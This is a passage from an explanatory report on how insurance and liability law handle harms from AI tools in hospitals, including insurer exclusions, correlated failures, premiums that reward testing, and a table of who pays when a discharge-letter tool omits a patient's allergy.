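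### What insurers could change

Some insurers have begun to avoid AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from American regulators to offer policies that exclude liability for AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An optional exclusion takes effect only if an insurer adds it to a policy, so these filings do not show how many businesses have lost cover. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a commercial notice to insurance brokers, warns that the new product liability law may leave gaps in existing business policies.

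Insurers worry about many customers making claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a €1 million claim in a year, so it expects to pay €10 million a year. If the hospitals' failures are independent, it will face more than 20 claims less than once every 500 years. If all the hospitals use the same model and fail only when a bad update affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but a small insurer could not survive the bad year.

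Insurers could still reward testing. In the earlier example of a two-week assessment, a supplier that bore only a tenth of the harm had no financial reason to wait. It would have one if it bore more than about 37% of the harm (the €56,000 of lost benefits divided by the €150,000 of harm avoided). An insurer that expected to pay for all the harm could give the supplier the same incentive by cutting the premium for a tested product by more than €56,000.

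For this to work, the insurer needs test results it can trust. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy needs a measured level of performance to compare against, so the tool has to be assessed before it is insured. If an insurer charged every developer the same premium, a careful one would gain nothing from testing, and generous cover might encourage carelessness.

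Refusing to insure AI systems is an imprecise way to control their risks. A hospital that cannot get cover may decide not to use a system, which could stop the release of a dangerous system or a useful one. A poorly funded start-up may operate without insurance, and an injured patient could then win in court against a company that has no money to pay damages.

### The missing allergy in court

The patient whose letter omitted a penicillin allergy had a severe reaction. Under Dutch law, the patient could sue the hospital for careless treatment there, no matter which of its doctors signed the letter. If the new product rules apply to the tool, the patient could also claim compensation from Epic. The table below assumes that the Netherlands has transposed the directive.

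| Harm | Who might pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A severe reaction, after the tool dropped a recorded allergy | Epic, possibly OpenAI, or the hospital | Proving that the omission was a defect, or that the hospital was careless |
| The same reaction, with an old version of the tool | Probably the hospital | The old product law may not cover software |
| A reaction to an allergy that nobody had recorded | Whoever carelessly failed to ask about it | The tool may have worked properly |
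| Private details sent to the wrong person | Whichever organisation broke data protection law | The patient must prove damage |
| Worse letters for patients who speak little Dutch | Perhaps the hospital, under discrimination law | Language alone may not count as a protected trait, and nobody may compare the letters |
| An unnecessary trip and a lost day's pay, but no injury | Probably nobody | The directive excludes the loss, and a lawsuit would cost more than it is worth |
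| An injury that nobody traces to the letter | Nobody | The patient does not know there is a claim |
| Time that family doctors spend finding missing information | Nobody | Each loss is tiny, and no law clearly provides compensation |

Family doctors could lose a lot of time in total to hospital letters that lack a follow-up plan. If a national health service sent 20,000 letters a day, 5% lacked a plan and each gap took a doctor ten minutes to resolve, doctors would lose about 167 hours a day. No single letter would justify a claim, so hospitals would never have to pay for that time.
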